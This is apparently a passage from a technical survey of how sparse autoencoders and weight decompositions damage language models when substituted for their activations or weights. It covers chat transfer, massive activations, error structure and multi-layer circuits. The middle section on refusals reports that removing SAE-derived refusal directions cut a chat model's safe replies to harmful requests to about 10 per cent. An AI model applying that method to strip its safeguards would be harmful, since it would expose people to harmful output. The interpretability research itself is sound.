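Many researchers would use another language model to read the transcripts, since it can score thousands of them. *Line of Sight* used GPT-4o mini to judge the coherence of replies from a steered model, and checked its scores against human judgements of 600 replies. Crowd workers saw two replies to the same question and chose the more coherent one, with ten judgements for each pair. Their choices agreed well with GPT-4o mini's scores.

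However, coherence is easier to judge than truth. When the researchers steered LLaVA-NeXT with a latent for water, it described a moat in a picture of a cannon on dry land. When they steered it toward pizza, it described a photograph of a chicken, in good English, as a thick-crust pizza on a wooden table. A judge that scores only the language would give these replies high scores. It also needs the correct answer and a separate score for whether the reply is true. The agreement with human readers was also measured on steered replies, so it needs checking again on replies from a model with an SAE inserted, which may go wrong in other ways.

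## Which inputs suffer most, and why the errors do so much harm

Most SAEs learn from web text, but a researcher who looks for faults by conversation is talking to a chat model. If the degraded model starts to ramble, the SAE may be bad at all text, or only at text unlike its training data. Researchers have compared SAEs on different kinds of text to find which they handle worst, and have tried to explain why an SAE's errors often do more harm than random errors of the same size.

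### SAEs from base models in chat models

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on a base model still works in the chat model made from it. They trained one SAE on each version, at a middle layer and on the same web text, then inserted each into the chat version. For Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, the chat model's loss was almost the same with either SAE. The base SAE did not transfer for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose base and chat weights differed unusually widely.

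These results leave out a few extreme activations, between 0.05 and 0.22 per cent of the total. Many were at the marker that begins a text, and most of the others were at newlines or within the first ten tokens. An SAE trained on the other version of the model reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread to the rest of the text. For Mistral-7B, Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the base SAE on another 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million used to train a new SAE.

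Someone who inserts a base model's SAE at every token of a conversation could therefore get nonsense because of one badly reconstructed token at the start. Rerunning the conversation with the original activation at that token would show whether that error was the cause.

Kissane and colleagues also had the Mistral chat model answer about 50 instructions, and inserted either the base model's SAE or the chat model's own on only the prompts or only the replies. Both SAEs reconstructed this text worse than web text, and the chat model's SAE had little advantage, so the unfamiliar text evidently hurt reconstruction more than the unfamiliar model did.

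A larger test supports this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and measured the fraction of variance the SAEs failed to explain. Switching from web text to chat text increased this fraction by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. The Qwen models showed almost no increase, perhaps because the training data for their base versions already included many conversations.

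Kissane and colleagues thought SAEs transfer because the base and chat models' activations are so similar. Galichin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. For 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, they found that the cosine similarity between the base and chat activations was below 0.9, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The base SAEs still reconstructed these chat activations reasonably well, but with largely different latents from those used for the base activations. They conclude that chat training mostly makes a model use its existing concepts in new situations. If so, a base SAE should have most of the latents that a chat model needs. However, they did not run the chat models with the reconstructions inserted, and variance explained is a poor guide to behaviour.

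### Refusals and the training text

Refusing harmful requests is a good test case because it is common in chats and rare on the web. In a follow-up the same year, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane's team trained two SAEs on activations from the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, one using text from the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had the same settings and were trained on 400 million tokens each. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, from inserting each SAE.

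| SAE's training text | Loss increase on chat text | Loss increase on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Web | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text. On chat text, the two SAEs recovered 96.2 and 95.1 per cent of the loss, so they would probably have seemed interchangeable to anyone who looked only at that measure.

They differed much more on refusals. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, the team averaged the activations at the last token of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless prompts:

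r = mean of x (harmful) − mean of x (harmless)

Doing the same with the reconstructions gives r̂, the version of the direction that survives in the SAE's output. Since x = x̂ + e, the part that does not survive is

r − r̂ = mean of e (harmful) − mean of e (harmless)

So whatever the SAE misses about refusal is in the error term, and insertion deletes it.

The chat SAE's version of the direction was much closer to the original, and just one of its latents approximated the direction better than 32 latents from the web SAE combined. That latent was active at the end of harmful requests, while the closest match in the web SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general. The team's explanation is that the web contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with about 33,000 latents gains little by using one to represent such instructions.

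The SAE's training text again mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

Given these results, inserting the web SAE should make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. It might also make the model refuse harmless questions that mention bombs, if the reconstruction preserves the topic but not the difference between a request and a mention. The study doesn't test either prediction, because it counted refusals without inserting a reconstruction. The team removed the direction of each SAE's best latent from the model's otherwise intact activations and counted refusals of 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat SAE's latent suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and removing the web SAE's latent worked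 less well.

A larger SAE trained on web text might do better. Galichin and colleagues used one with about 65,000 latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful prompts and combined them to match the refusal direction as closely as possible, but the cosine similarity was only 0.51. Even so, removing the combined direction cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. An imperfect copy of the direction can therefore have much of the same effect. But they fitted the combination to a direction they already knew, whereas an inserted SAE has to produce the right strengths for its latents by itself.

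Kissane's team studied one very small model, using one SAE of an older type for each dataset. Their recommendation to train on text from the domain of interest is sensible, but an SAE that specialises in chats also does more damage on web text (see the table).

### Training on the model's own text

A more radical approach is to train the SAE on text the model generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only the beginning-of-text marker and recorded the output. They suspected that web text contains material the model never learned to handle, and that SAEs trained on such material learn latents that reflect the dataset more than the model.

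They compared these SAEs with others trained on two web collections, the Pile and FineWeb, and measured the loss increase on five kinds of text. SAEs trained on the models' own text did clearly better than those trained on FineWeb, but about as well as those trained on the Pile. Switching from FineWeb to the Pile therefore helped about as much as switching from FineWeb to the models' own text.

One reason may be that the generated text was too narrow. Its first tokens covered only 10 per cent of the vocabulary for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4 per cent for Gemma 2B. Most of the vocabulary still appeared somewhere in each collection of texts, so it is unclear how much the narrow range of first tokens limited their content.

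The method is still interesting for anyone who wants to talk to a degraded model, because an SAE trained on the model's own writing might do less damage over a long answer than one trained on web text. Cho and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't use any chat or reasoning models. Text that a base model writes without a prompt may not resemble a chatbot's replies.

Their results also complicate the use of a second SAE as a control. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, and counted how many latents in one had a close match in the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 9 to 11 per cent had a match across the three training texts. Two such SAEs could easily damage different abilities. But different latents can span much the same space, so the reconstructions may be more alike than the dictionaries.

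### One dominant direction

Extreme activations cause trouble even when an SAE was trained on the right model and the right text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten models, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, because a few tokens have enormous values along it. These tokens are often attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention from later tokens regardless of what they mean. The paper's SAEs could use 64 latents on each token. In the three models for which the paper gives counts, about 63 of those latents went to the dominant direction at the extreme tokens, which left almost none for the rest of the activation.

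The remedy is to handle this direction separately. If v is a vector of length one along it and μ is the average activation, the SAE receives x − μ with the part along v removed. The later layers then receive

x̂ = μ + b + Wz + ( v · (x − μ) ) v

The last term restores the part along v exactly and requires one extra number per token. The table shows how this changed the loss increase, in nats, for seven of the nine models tested.

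| Model | Ordinary SAE | Dominant direction handled separately | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 0.175 | 1% |

In Qwen, the SAE kept over 99 per cent of the improvement in reconstruction even with one of its 64 latents removed to offset the extra number, so the improvement doesn't come from simply having one more number.

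Qwen is probably an exception because the dominant direction took up latents on ordinary tokens too. On an ordinary token, about 27 of Qwen's 64 latents went to that direction, compared with about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. Even so, the squared error outside the dominant direction fell by 88 per cent at the extreme tokens, compared with 15 per cent at ordinary ones. The extreme tokens made up less than 2 per cent of the text but accounted for two thirds of the total reduction.

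Exempting only the first token may be enough for some models. Excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. A researcher who exempts only the first token of a Qwen conversation will therefore miss the problem.

If later tokens in every text attend to the extreme tokens, reconstructing those tokens badly should harm all subjects to some extent. Handling the direction separately should then raise Qwen's benchmark scores fairly evenly and barely change Llama's. The evidence so far covers only next-token loss, measured with one SAE of each kind per model on passages of up to 128 tokens. With the direction handled separately, more than half of the loss increase remained even in Qwen, and about 90 per cent or more remained in the other models, so most of the damage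 must have another cause.

### Random errors of the same size

A natural question is whether SAE errors are worse than other errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 with Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, the ones that Anders and Bloom also used. For each activation x, he chose a random vector x′ at the same distance from x as the reconstruction:

|x′ − x| = |x̂ − x|

He then inserted either the reconstruction x̂ or the random vector x′ at every token and compared the KL divergence from the original model across 2 million tokens. With SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and increased the loss two to four times as much. With SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, they caused only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much divergence.

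Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but correcting for length did not remove it. He also replaced the activation at only one token, to test whether the gap arose because the SAE makes related errors at neighbouring tokens, which add up, while random errors tend to cancel. The reconstruction still caused more than twice the divergence that a random error did. The whole distribution of divergences had shifted upward, so a few terrible reconstructions weren't responsible for the high average.

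The results varied widely between tokens, however. For several tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random vector, and others did far more. Across the vocabulary, this gap in harm had almost no correlation with how common a token was, although the tokens with the largest average gaps seemed rare at first. The best predictor he found was the gap at other layers, so some tokens in context are consistently hard for SAEs.

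One commenter argued that the result might be good news for SAEs. The later layers presumably respond to particular directions in the activation and ignore small disturbances along them. In GPT-2 small, an activation has 768 numbers, so a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only 10/√768, or about 0.4, along any given direction. If an SAE has learned the right directions but gets one strength slightly wrong, an error of length 10 lies entirely along a direction that matters, so it would do more harm than random noise of the same size.

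Gurnee found the argument sensible but incomplete, because it implies that reconstructions should nearly always be worse than random vectors, and many were not. A second commenter suggested that the SAE leaves some features out completely, while random noise disturbs all of them a little. Gurnee thought something like this was probably going on.

A breakdown of the damage by subject could help us tell whether it comes from slightly wrong feature strengths, which should mildly damage many abilities, or from missing features, which should severely damage a few.

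A third objection was that random directions are an unfair comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and changes along most of the low-variance directions may have little or no effect on later layers. A commenter who tried to replicate the result on the outputs of individual blocks found that sensitivity to noise varies between places in a model. Random noise did a great deal of damage at the first attention layer of GPT-2 small. This doesn't contradict Gurnee's figures, because the commenter matched the noise by cosine similarity instead of distance.

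Later research mostly supports the third objection. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved activations in GPT-2 by increasing amounts and recorded the effect on the output. They found plateaus around real activations, where a random disturbance has very little effect until it reaches a certain size. Moving a real activation toward another real activation changed the output more than moving it in a random direction.

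That comparison had a flaw of its own, as Lee (2024) explains, because the direction involved subtracting the original activation. If y is the other activation, moving a fraction a of the way from x to y gives

x + a(y − x) = (1 − a)x + ay

Moving x toward y adds some of y and weakens everything in x. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) therefore used random directions that don't involve x. Compared with these, the divergence caused by SAE errors was no longer unusually high. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report saying he is less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

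SAE errors are no less harmful for this, since the loss increase stays the same. What changes is the explanation. An SAE's errors apparently lie along directions that real activations use, and any disturbance along such directions does about as much harm. For the matched-noise control, it follows that uniformly random directions are too gentle. A better version takes two activations y₁ and y₂ from unrelated texts and replaces x with

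x + |e| · (y₁ − y₂) / |y₁ − y₂|

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that disturbing activations along the latent directions of some SAEs affected the output more than the new baseline did, while the directions of other SAEs affected it less. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. An error in one latent's strength may therefore do more harm in a very sparse SAE, though such an SAE also has fewer active latents to get wrong.

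Reconstructions may also be more fragile than real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations by adding up SAE latents (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024). When the number of latents and the similarities between them were realistic, these activations resembled real ones in some tests of sensitivity, but they lacked plateaus, the surrounding regions where small changes barely affect the model's output. If the same is true of reconstructions, a degraded model should be more sensitive to further disturbances. One could check this by adding small amounts of noise to both the original and degraded models and seeing whether the degraded model's scores fall faster.

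### Predictable and unpredictable error

SAE errors are also surprisingly easy to predict. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried to predict the error term from the activation with a linear rule, a fixed matrix B that multiplies x. This splits the error in two:

e = Bx + n

Bx is the part the rule predicts and n is the remainder. (The rule also includes a constant, omitted here.) B was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000, for SAEs from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

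The toy SAE from earlier shows how each part of the error can arise. Its second latent responds only to the third number in the activation, t, and subtracts 0.5 from it. The error in that position is t when t is below 0.5, because the latent stays inactive, and 0.5 when t is above 0.5. If t is almost always below 0.5, a linear rule predicts the error nearly perfectly. If t often falls on both sides of 0.5, no straight line fits the error exactly, and some of it remains in n.

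For real SAEs, the linear rule predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent and was smaller for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. A rule that used the full activation to predict only the size of the error accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation between tokens. Beyond the first few layers, predicting the size from which word the token is, or from how badly the model predicts the next one, worked much less well. A token's context seems to be mostly what makes it hard for an SAE, which fits with Gurnee's failure to find a pattern in the tokens themselves.

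To compare the harm from each part of the error, Engels and colleagues added the parts back one at a time. They gave the later layers of Gemma 2 9B either x̂ + Bx or x̂ + n and measured how much of the loss increase disappeared. Each part did harm roughly in proportion to its size, though the predictable part perhaps did slightly more. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two parts were about equal in size, so each caused very roughly half of the loss increase.

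In the middle layers, however, increasing the number of latents while keeping L0 the same shrank the predictable part but hardly changed the remainder. This largely explains why larger SAEs fail on the same contexts as smaller ones, since a token with a large remainder in a small SAE still has a large remainder in a larger one. In some other layers, the remainder did shrink a little as the SAE grew.

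The researchers suspect that much of the remainder isn't made of features that a larger SAE would learn. They trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on the remainder left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The gap in unexplained variance is small for such a strong conclusion. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the remainder almost unchanged. Raising L0 did reduce the remainder, but it also left people with more active latents to interpret.

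Adding Bx back to the reconstruction would improve the degraded model but wouldn't make it easier to understand, because B is a large matrix of unlabeled numbers. As a compromise, the paper suggests letting the SAE pass a few directions through uncompressed. Treating the dominant direction in Qwen separately is a version of this with only one direction, and its uneven benefits suggest that other models would need more than one.

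The split predicts that enlarging an SAE will restore answers that depended on concepts missing from the small dictionary, while answers spoiled by the remainder will stay wrong until L0 rises. So far, researchers have tested the split only on the size of errors and on average loss, and Anders and Bloom's stress test suggests that neither reliably indicates which answers change. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B would allow a direct test, since they come in several sizes, up to about a million latents. A researcher could insert each size at the same layer, with a similar L0, and record which lost answers return as the dictionary grows.

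## Decompositions inserted at many layers, and decompositions of weights

With one SAE in place, a researcher can see what a model represents at one layer, but all the other layers still run on unexplained weights. Suppose the model correctly gives "go" a higher probability than "goes" after "The girls that the assistants hate". A latent at an early layer might represent a plural noun, and one at a later layer a plural subject. To show that the first leads to the second, and the second to the verb, the researcher needs latents at both layers. For the explanation to be complete, the later layers should also receive only what the latents carry, which means inserting both SAEs and leaving out both error terms.

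### How errors pass from one SAE to the next

The second SAE doesn't receive the activation it would receive in an intact model. Call that activation h, and let δ be the change that the first SAE's error causes in it. If S(h + δ) is the second SAE's output, its difference from the correct activation is

h − S(h + δ) = [ (h + δ) − S(h + δ) ] − δ

The part in brackets is the error the second SAE makes on the activation it receives, and δ is the error already in that activation. The two can partly cancel, because an SAE with no latents for δ will remove some of it. But the second SAE was trained on undamaged activations, so damaged ones may also increase the error it makes.

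The toy SAE from earlier shows how errors can build up. It turned (2.0, 1.0, 0.3) into (1.36, 1.02, 0), with a squared error of about 10 per cent. Suppose the next layer adds nothing and the researcher inserts the same SAE again. Latent 1 now has a match of 1.7 instead of 2.2, so its strength falls to 1.2 and the output is (0.96, 0.72, 0). The squared error relative to the original activation is now 25 per cent, and a third insertion raises it to 49 per cent. Testing each SAE separately on the original activation would show an error of only about 10 per cent.

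Chen and colleagues measured the combined damage in Llama-3.1-8B, using public SAEs with about 131,000 latents, 50 of them active on each token. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability of the correct token.

| SAEs inserted | Layers | Loss (nats) | Correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 1 in 35 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 | about 1 in 20,000 |
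| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 1 in 2,500 |

With five SAEs, the model did worse than one that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. The paper doesn't state the intact model's loss, so we can't calculate the exact increases, but the loss with seven SAEs is 4.3 nats higher than with three. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a single SAE raised this model's loss by only 0.089 nats, and seven such increases would add up to about 0.6. The two papers used different SAEs and test conditions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

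Five SAEs did more damage than seven, so the damage depends on more than the number of SAEs. Only the set of five includes layers 6, 18 and 30, so the SAE at one of these layers may be especially harmful. Removing one SAE at a time would help to test this. Fine-tuning the model around the seven SAEs lowered the loss to 2.78 nats, but the researcher is then explaining a changed model.

### SAEs trained on what is new at each layer

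Much of the activation at one layer is carried forward from earlier layers through the residual stream. Ordinary SAEs have to represent this material again at every layer. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove it first. For two chosen layers with activations h₁ and h₂, they fit a matrix A and a constant c that predict the second activation from the first, and train the later SAE only on the remainder:

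r = h₂ − (A h₁ + c)

If r̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of this remainder and ĥ₁ is the reconstruction at the earlier layer, the later layers receive

ĥ₂ = A ĥ₁ + c + r̂

When the SAEs run together, the second SAE's input is the arriving activation minus (A ĥ₁ + c). If the first SAE's error has spread roughly as A predicts, this subtraction removes most of it. The inherited error is still in the output, because A ĥ₁ is added back, but the second SAE's input is closer to the inputs it was trained on.

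Poduval and colleagues inserted four to seven SAEs at a time into Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents in each. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, depending on the layers, while a new kind, ReSAEs, raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. Even with ReSAEs, the degraded model typically gives the correct token only a third to a half of its original probability.

The results for Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at four layers, are another reason to distrust variance explained. ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 per cent of the variance, against 82 to 90 per cent for ordinary SAEs, but gave a lower loss when each SAE could have 160 or 320 active latents. With fewer active latents, ordinary SAEs gave the lower loss, perhaps because so few latents cannot encode the remainder well enough to give later layers the information they need.

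Each method was also tested with every SAE receiving the intact model's activation. In this test, ReSAEs raised Gemma's loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats, but the difference from the 0.74 to 1.09 nats above should not be attributed entirely to inherited errors. Each SAE overwrites the residual stream, so the last insertion erases whatever the earlier ones changed, and the small increase mostly measures how well the method reconstructs the activation at the last chosen layer. For that reconstruction, ReSAEs also use the latents of all the earlier chosen layers, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own.

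To see whether the damage adds up, Poduval's team compared the loss increase from all the SAEs together with the sum of their separate increases:

ΔL(all together) − Σ ΔL(each alone)

For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, the combined damage was much smaller than the sum of the damage from each SAE alone, especially with few active latents. This could happen without the errors cancelling, because if one SAE has already ruined most predictions, a second has less left to ruin. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents, the combined damage was much closer to the sum, so tests of single layers were a better guide to it.

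A researcher who uses ReSAEs also has to accept the matrix A as part of the explanation. Like the matrix that predicts part of an SAE's error, A is large and unlabeled. It may be easier to accept than that matrix because it describes how information passes from one layer to another, but it still carries information that the later layer's latents do not.

### Replacement models and error nodes

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, took a different approach in its 2025 work on tracing computations. Its replacement model uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and at every later one. If zⱼ holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer j, the predicted output of the block at layer k is

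ŷₖ = W₁ₖz₁ + W₂ₖz₂ + … + Wₖₖzₖ

where Wⱼₖ holds the directions that those latents write at layer k. (The equation omits a constant.) One latent can therefore stand in for something that the original model builds up or repeats over several layers. The attention layers keep their original weights, so the replacement model doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier tokens to use.

Anthropic reported that its replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of cases. That is impressive for a model with none of its original feed-forward blocks, but too low to keep a conversation close to the original. If the models agreed half the time, independently at each token, they would agree on ten tokens in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. Not every disagreement is a mistake, since the replacement model may have predicted a synonym.

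To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a second version that gives exactly the original output. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the true output of every feed-forward block. They then fix the attention patterns and add an error node at each token and layer:

eₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

Here yₖ is the true output, so adding eₖ to the prediction restores yₖ. Because this happens at every layer, the final prediction must match the original model's. As with a single SAE, arithmetic guarantees this match, but only for the recorded prompt. If the researcher changes one word, the old error nodes no longer supply the right corrections.

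The resulting graph shows which latents influence which others, but some of the influence may pass through error nodes, which have no description. This share tends to be larger for complex or unusual prompts. A graph can therefore look like a full explanation even when the replacement model would get the prompt wrong on its own. A simple check is to run the same prompt without the error nodes.

### What the error nodes do in subject-verb agreement

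Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits also combine latents with error nodes, but use separate SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. To find out what the error nodes contribute, one team applied the method to Gemma-2-2B on the task of choosing the right verb form after phrases like the one about the girls and the assistants.

The team scored each sentence by how strongly the model favoured the correct form over the wrong one. Call this score m. A circuit C is the set of latents and error nodes that the researcher leaves running, with all the others fixed at their averages. Its faithfulness is

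F = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(original) − m(∅) )

where m(∅) is the score with every node fixed at its average. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the original model, and 0 means it does no better than the averages.

The mean faithfulness was misleading at first because F could be very large on sentences where the original model was unsure of the verb, which made the denominator close to zero. When the team kept only the third of the sentences on which the model was most confident, the mean for one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even this mean described few individual sentences, since the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

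Removing the error nodes on the residual stream did far more harm than removing those on the attention and feed-forward outputs. Fixing the residual error nodes at the last word to their averages, in all but the final two layers, lowered faithfulness to 0.13. The team then restored selected latents in later layers to their values in the intact model.

| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
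| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject latent at layer 18 | no improvement |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | up to about 0.6 |
| The top 25 in layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.85 |
| The top 3 in layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

The SAEs therefore have latents for what the model needs to choose the verb, but they miss something at earlier layers that the model uses to compute those latents. Removing the error nodes in layers 14 to 17 did the most harm. Removing those from layer 18 onward did little harm, except at the last layer, where no group of restored latents could replace the error node.

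There are at least two explanations. The early SAEs may lack some ordinary features. Or the model may build up the plural-subject feature over several layers, so that no SAE at a single layer identifies the unfinished versions as features. The team doubted the first explanation, partly because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to lack the same common grammatical feature. They favoured the second but couldn't establish it.

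The restored values came from the intact model, so the experiment doesn't show that the degraded model could have computed them. But the method is useful for locating damage. If a degraded model gets a question wrong, and restoring a few latents at layer 18 corrects it, the researcher knows to look for the fault before layer 18. The team called its results preliminary, and they cover a single grammatical task. The team also fixed the errors at their averages, whereas inserting an SAE without its error term sets them to zero. With the errors at zero, restoring latents from layer 18 onward worked even better.

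### Running a model on part of its weights

Weight decompositions could avoid some of these problems because their parts add up to the model's own weights, and the same method works for attention and feed-forward layers. In the versions that researchers have applied to language models, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how well the incoming activation matches the direction v, then writes that amount along the direction u. Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. Including every term restores the original matrix exactly, so the approximation only begins when the researcher leaves out the terms that a given token supposedly doesn't need:

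output = m₁u₁(v₁·x) + m₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

The strength m is 1 for a subcomponent that is fully switched on and 0 for one that is off.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition chose the components for each input by estimating how much each one affected the output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call it impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement trains a second network to estimate how important each component is, and tests the estimates by weakening the supposedly unimportant ones by random amounts. It found the known mechanisms in toy models more reliably, but these models were only slightly larger than those used with the earlier method.

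Goodfire, an interpretability company, extended this method to the four-layer language model described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues added a stricter test that looks for the most harmful combination of weakened subcomponents, because two subcomponents can cancel each other. Suppose one adds 3 to a number inside the model and another subtracts 3. Leaving out both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a simple test, but leaving out only one shifts the number by 3. The new method is meant to count both as important.

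The second network marks an average of 205 subcomponents as important for each token, about 2 per cent of those in use. Running only these cut the model's effective compute to about 12 per cent. Since running every subcomponent does almost no harm, much of the damage appears to come from leaving out subcomponents that matter slightly.

The stricter test adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents step by step to do as much harm as possible, which shows how far the importance estimates can be wrong.

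| Steps in the search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the predictions are almost unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, and a deliberately harmful combination is certainly unlike anything in ordinary use. But "unimportant" evidently means something weaker than "safe to change in any way". The network that estimates importance is also unexplained, so even people who understood every subcomponent would not know how that network selects the right 205.

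When the researchers replaced all four feed-forward blocks of the same model at once, their subcomponents increased the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting sparsity. However, they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each block's output. When the training objectives matched, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

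### Attempts with larger models

It is unclear how well Goodfire's method scales. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. With Goodfire's components, the language model was right 37 per cent of the time for GPT-2, but only 20 and 22 per cent for the larger models. With components from the paper's own method, it was right 57 to 68 per cent of the time. The main difference is that the paper's method trains each component to reproduce the output of its own matrix and ties it to a feature in the activations, while Goodfire's learns only from the model's final output.

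Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and someone more experienced with it might have got better results. They also extended their own method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, but used the result to trace circuits. Their main experiments measure whether people could interpret and edit the components, not how well the model writes or predicts text when only the active components run. An interpretable set of components could still leave out much of what the model does.

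Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did run a whole model on its decomposition in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They replace each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Unlike Goodfire's method, theirs uses the same connections for every token, so it needs no second network to choose them. With all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small replaced at once, the loss was 3.90 nats. (There are 48 matrices rather than 72 because GPT-2 stores three of each layer's attention matrices as one.) Fine-tuning the remaining connections reduced the loss to 3.44, so the errors that had built up across layers had raised the loss by at least 0.46 nats.

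Yan and colleagues also tested four narrow abilities: comparing numbers, working out which person a sentence refers to, completing a function's documentation, and choosing a gendered pronoun. These are closer to behavioural tests than average loss is. But the main score is a selected circuit's performance divided by that of the full replacement, not that of the original GPT-2. If the right answer led by 4 points in the original and by 2 in both the replacement and the circuit, the circuit would score 100 per cent even though half of the original lead had gone.

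### Benchmarks and conversations

No benchmark scores or conversations seem to be available for a language model that runs only on the active parts of a weight decomposition. The closest evidence is text samples from Bushnaq and colleagues, who had their model continue the same prompts with different subcomponents switched on. They judged its behaviour similar to the original's in most cases, and found that even 20 steps of the harmful search did not make the text entirely nonsensical. These are informal impressions of a 67-million-parameter model, which can continue a text but is far too small to hold a useful conversation.

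There is just as little evidence about models with several SAEs inserted. Chen and colleagues ran MMLU on models with a single SAE inserted, but measured only loss when they inserted several. Poduval and colleagues reported loss and tests of the latents. The sparse adapters for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are a partial exception because there are both mathematics scores and counts of repetitive text for them, but they replace only what reasoning training changed.

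Goodfire's model is too weak for MMLU, but it might be able to handle LAMBADA, a benchmark used on GPT-2 small that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. An earlier training checkpoint with the same loss as the decomposed model could serve as a control. The passages that only the decomposed model gets wrong would then be a good place to look for missing subcomponents.

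## Whether preserved behaviour means a good decomposition

An SAE may have latents for chemistry even if the degraded model fails at chemistry, and if the degraded model passes, the latents may still not capture what the model knows about chemistry.

### A lost ability may still be in the reconstruction

The toy SAE from earlier turned the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.3) into (1.36, 1.02, 0). Suppose a neuron in the next layer becomes active when the first number exceeds 1.5. It is active in the original model but not in the degraded one, so the degraded model loses any answer that depends on it. But if the SAE shrinks the first number by about a third on every token, a threshold of 1.0 would work as well on the reconstructions as 1.5 does on the original activations. The information is still there, and the next layer can't use it only because it was trained on larger values. The SAE replaced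 the third number with zero, however, and no adjustment to the next layer can recover it from this vector.

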